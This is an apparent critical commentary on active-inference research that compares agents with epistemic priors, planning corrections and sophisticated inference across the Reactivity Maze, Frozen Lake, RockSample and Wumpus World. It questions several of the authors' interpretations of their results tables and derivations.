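Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, use the Reactivity Maze to separate the wish for information from the ability to plan around it. They changed some settings, including the penalty for reading the cue, and let planned actions depend on the goal's location φ as well as on the agent's own state. They also tested an agent with epistemic priors whose planned actions could depend on neither. These are the results of 100 episodes:

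| Agent | Mean reward | Right goal | Safe exit | Read the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 0.33 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Preferences and planning correction | −0.12 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Epistemic priors | 0.97 | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| Epistemic priors, independent actions | −0.06 | 1% | 43% | 100% |
| G over fixed plans | 0.07 | 12% | 46% | 55% |
| Sophisticated inference | 0.93 | 95% | 0% | 100% |

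They conclude that an agent needs both a reason to seek information and a plan that can respond to it, and that tree search is only one way to produce such a plan. The comparison broadly supports this, but two rows need a different explanation.

The agent with the planning correction gave up the safe exit and guessed. Its planned actions could depend on φ even if it had not read the cue, so it probably planned as if it would learn the goal anyway, which is the same mistake QMDP makes.

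The agent with independent actions read the cue every time but reached the right goal only once. Nuijten and de Vries attribute this to its inability to plan conditional actions. But the agent replanned after every step, so once it knew the goal and saw where it had landed, a single fixed move with the dial at 4 would have taken it to the goal. That inability can't explain the whole failure unless the agent read the cue too late or had already turned the dial down.

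Nuijten and colleagues tested their full objective in three other grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes each. In Frozen Lake, a scan makes all later readings of the holes in the ice nearly exact. In RockSample, the agent can check whether a rock is good before sampling it, or leave for a reward of 1. In Wumpus World, a scan gives one clearer reading of nearby dangers.

| Agent | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, mean reward | Wumpus World, success |
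|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| With planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| With planning correction and transition entropy | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full objective | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The earlier method does well only on the lake, where the scan permanently lowers ambiguity. A check in RockSample changes only one reading, so its benefit in this objective comes entirely from novelty. Only the agent with the full objective checked rocks, and it collected 98.7% of the good ones.

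According to Nuijten and colleagues, checking has no value without the novelty term, and leaving at once is optimal. This is true of their planners, which hold the belief about φ fixed while they plan and so cannot account for a check changing a later decision, but it isn't true of reward maximisation in general. The agent that checked rocks earned 4.01 on average, so the best closed-loop policy for reward alone must earn at least that much over the same number of steps, which it cannot do by leaving at once. In the Reactivity Maze, the maximum reward is 1, and an agent that planned over its beliefs would read the cue to get it. None of the three papers includes such an agent among its baselines.

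If the belief is held fixed, a plan also gets credit twice for taking the same reading twice, as happens in van Oostrum and colleagues' maze.

### Explanation or restatement

An epistemic prior is the exponential of the term that the modeller wants, and free energy takes its logarithm, so the term reappears in the free energy. The same method works for any term. If we reverse the sign in the exponent of the third factor, variational inference gives an agent that avoids learning, and a factor of exp(−n), where n is the number of left turns in a plan, gives one that prefers plans with fewer left turns. The derivation therefore shows that curiosity is compatible with minimising free energy, but gives no reason to expect it.

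These factors are also unusual priors, and it would be more natural to call them costs. A prior normally describes what the agent believes before inference, but these factors depend on q, the result of the inference. To compute a plan's prior, the agent must already have the predictive entropy that the prior is supposed to introduce. The formulas are exact only if we leave the factors unnormalised, because their normalising constants would also depend on q.

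*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* says that the priors do not encode intuitive preferences and serve to make the free energy split into G and complexity. The case for them is partly practical, because once planning is an ordinary inference problem, the usual approximation methods become available. In the small T-maze, a full table for q needs 180,256 numbers, and its size grows exponentially with the number of steps. A version that treats one step at a time grows only linearly and could handle DoorKey, where the standard programs for minimising G could not run. Nuijten and de Vries make the narrower claim that a joint distribution over states and actions can represent what sophisticated inference does by tree search, and they leave open whether this saves any computation.

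The paper also claims a theoretical benefit, which is that perception, learning and planning would all minimise the same quantity. This is true of both its agent with epistemic priors and the baseline with preferences only, since both minimise variational free energy, yet the baseline never visited the cue.
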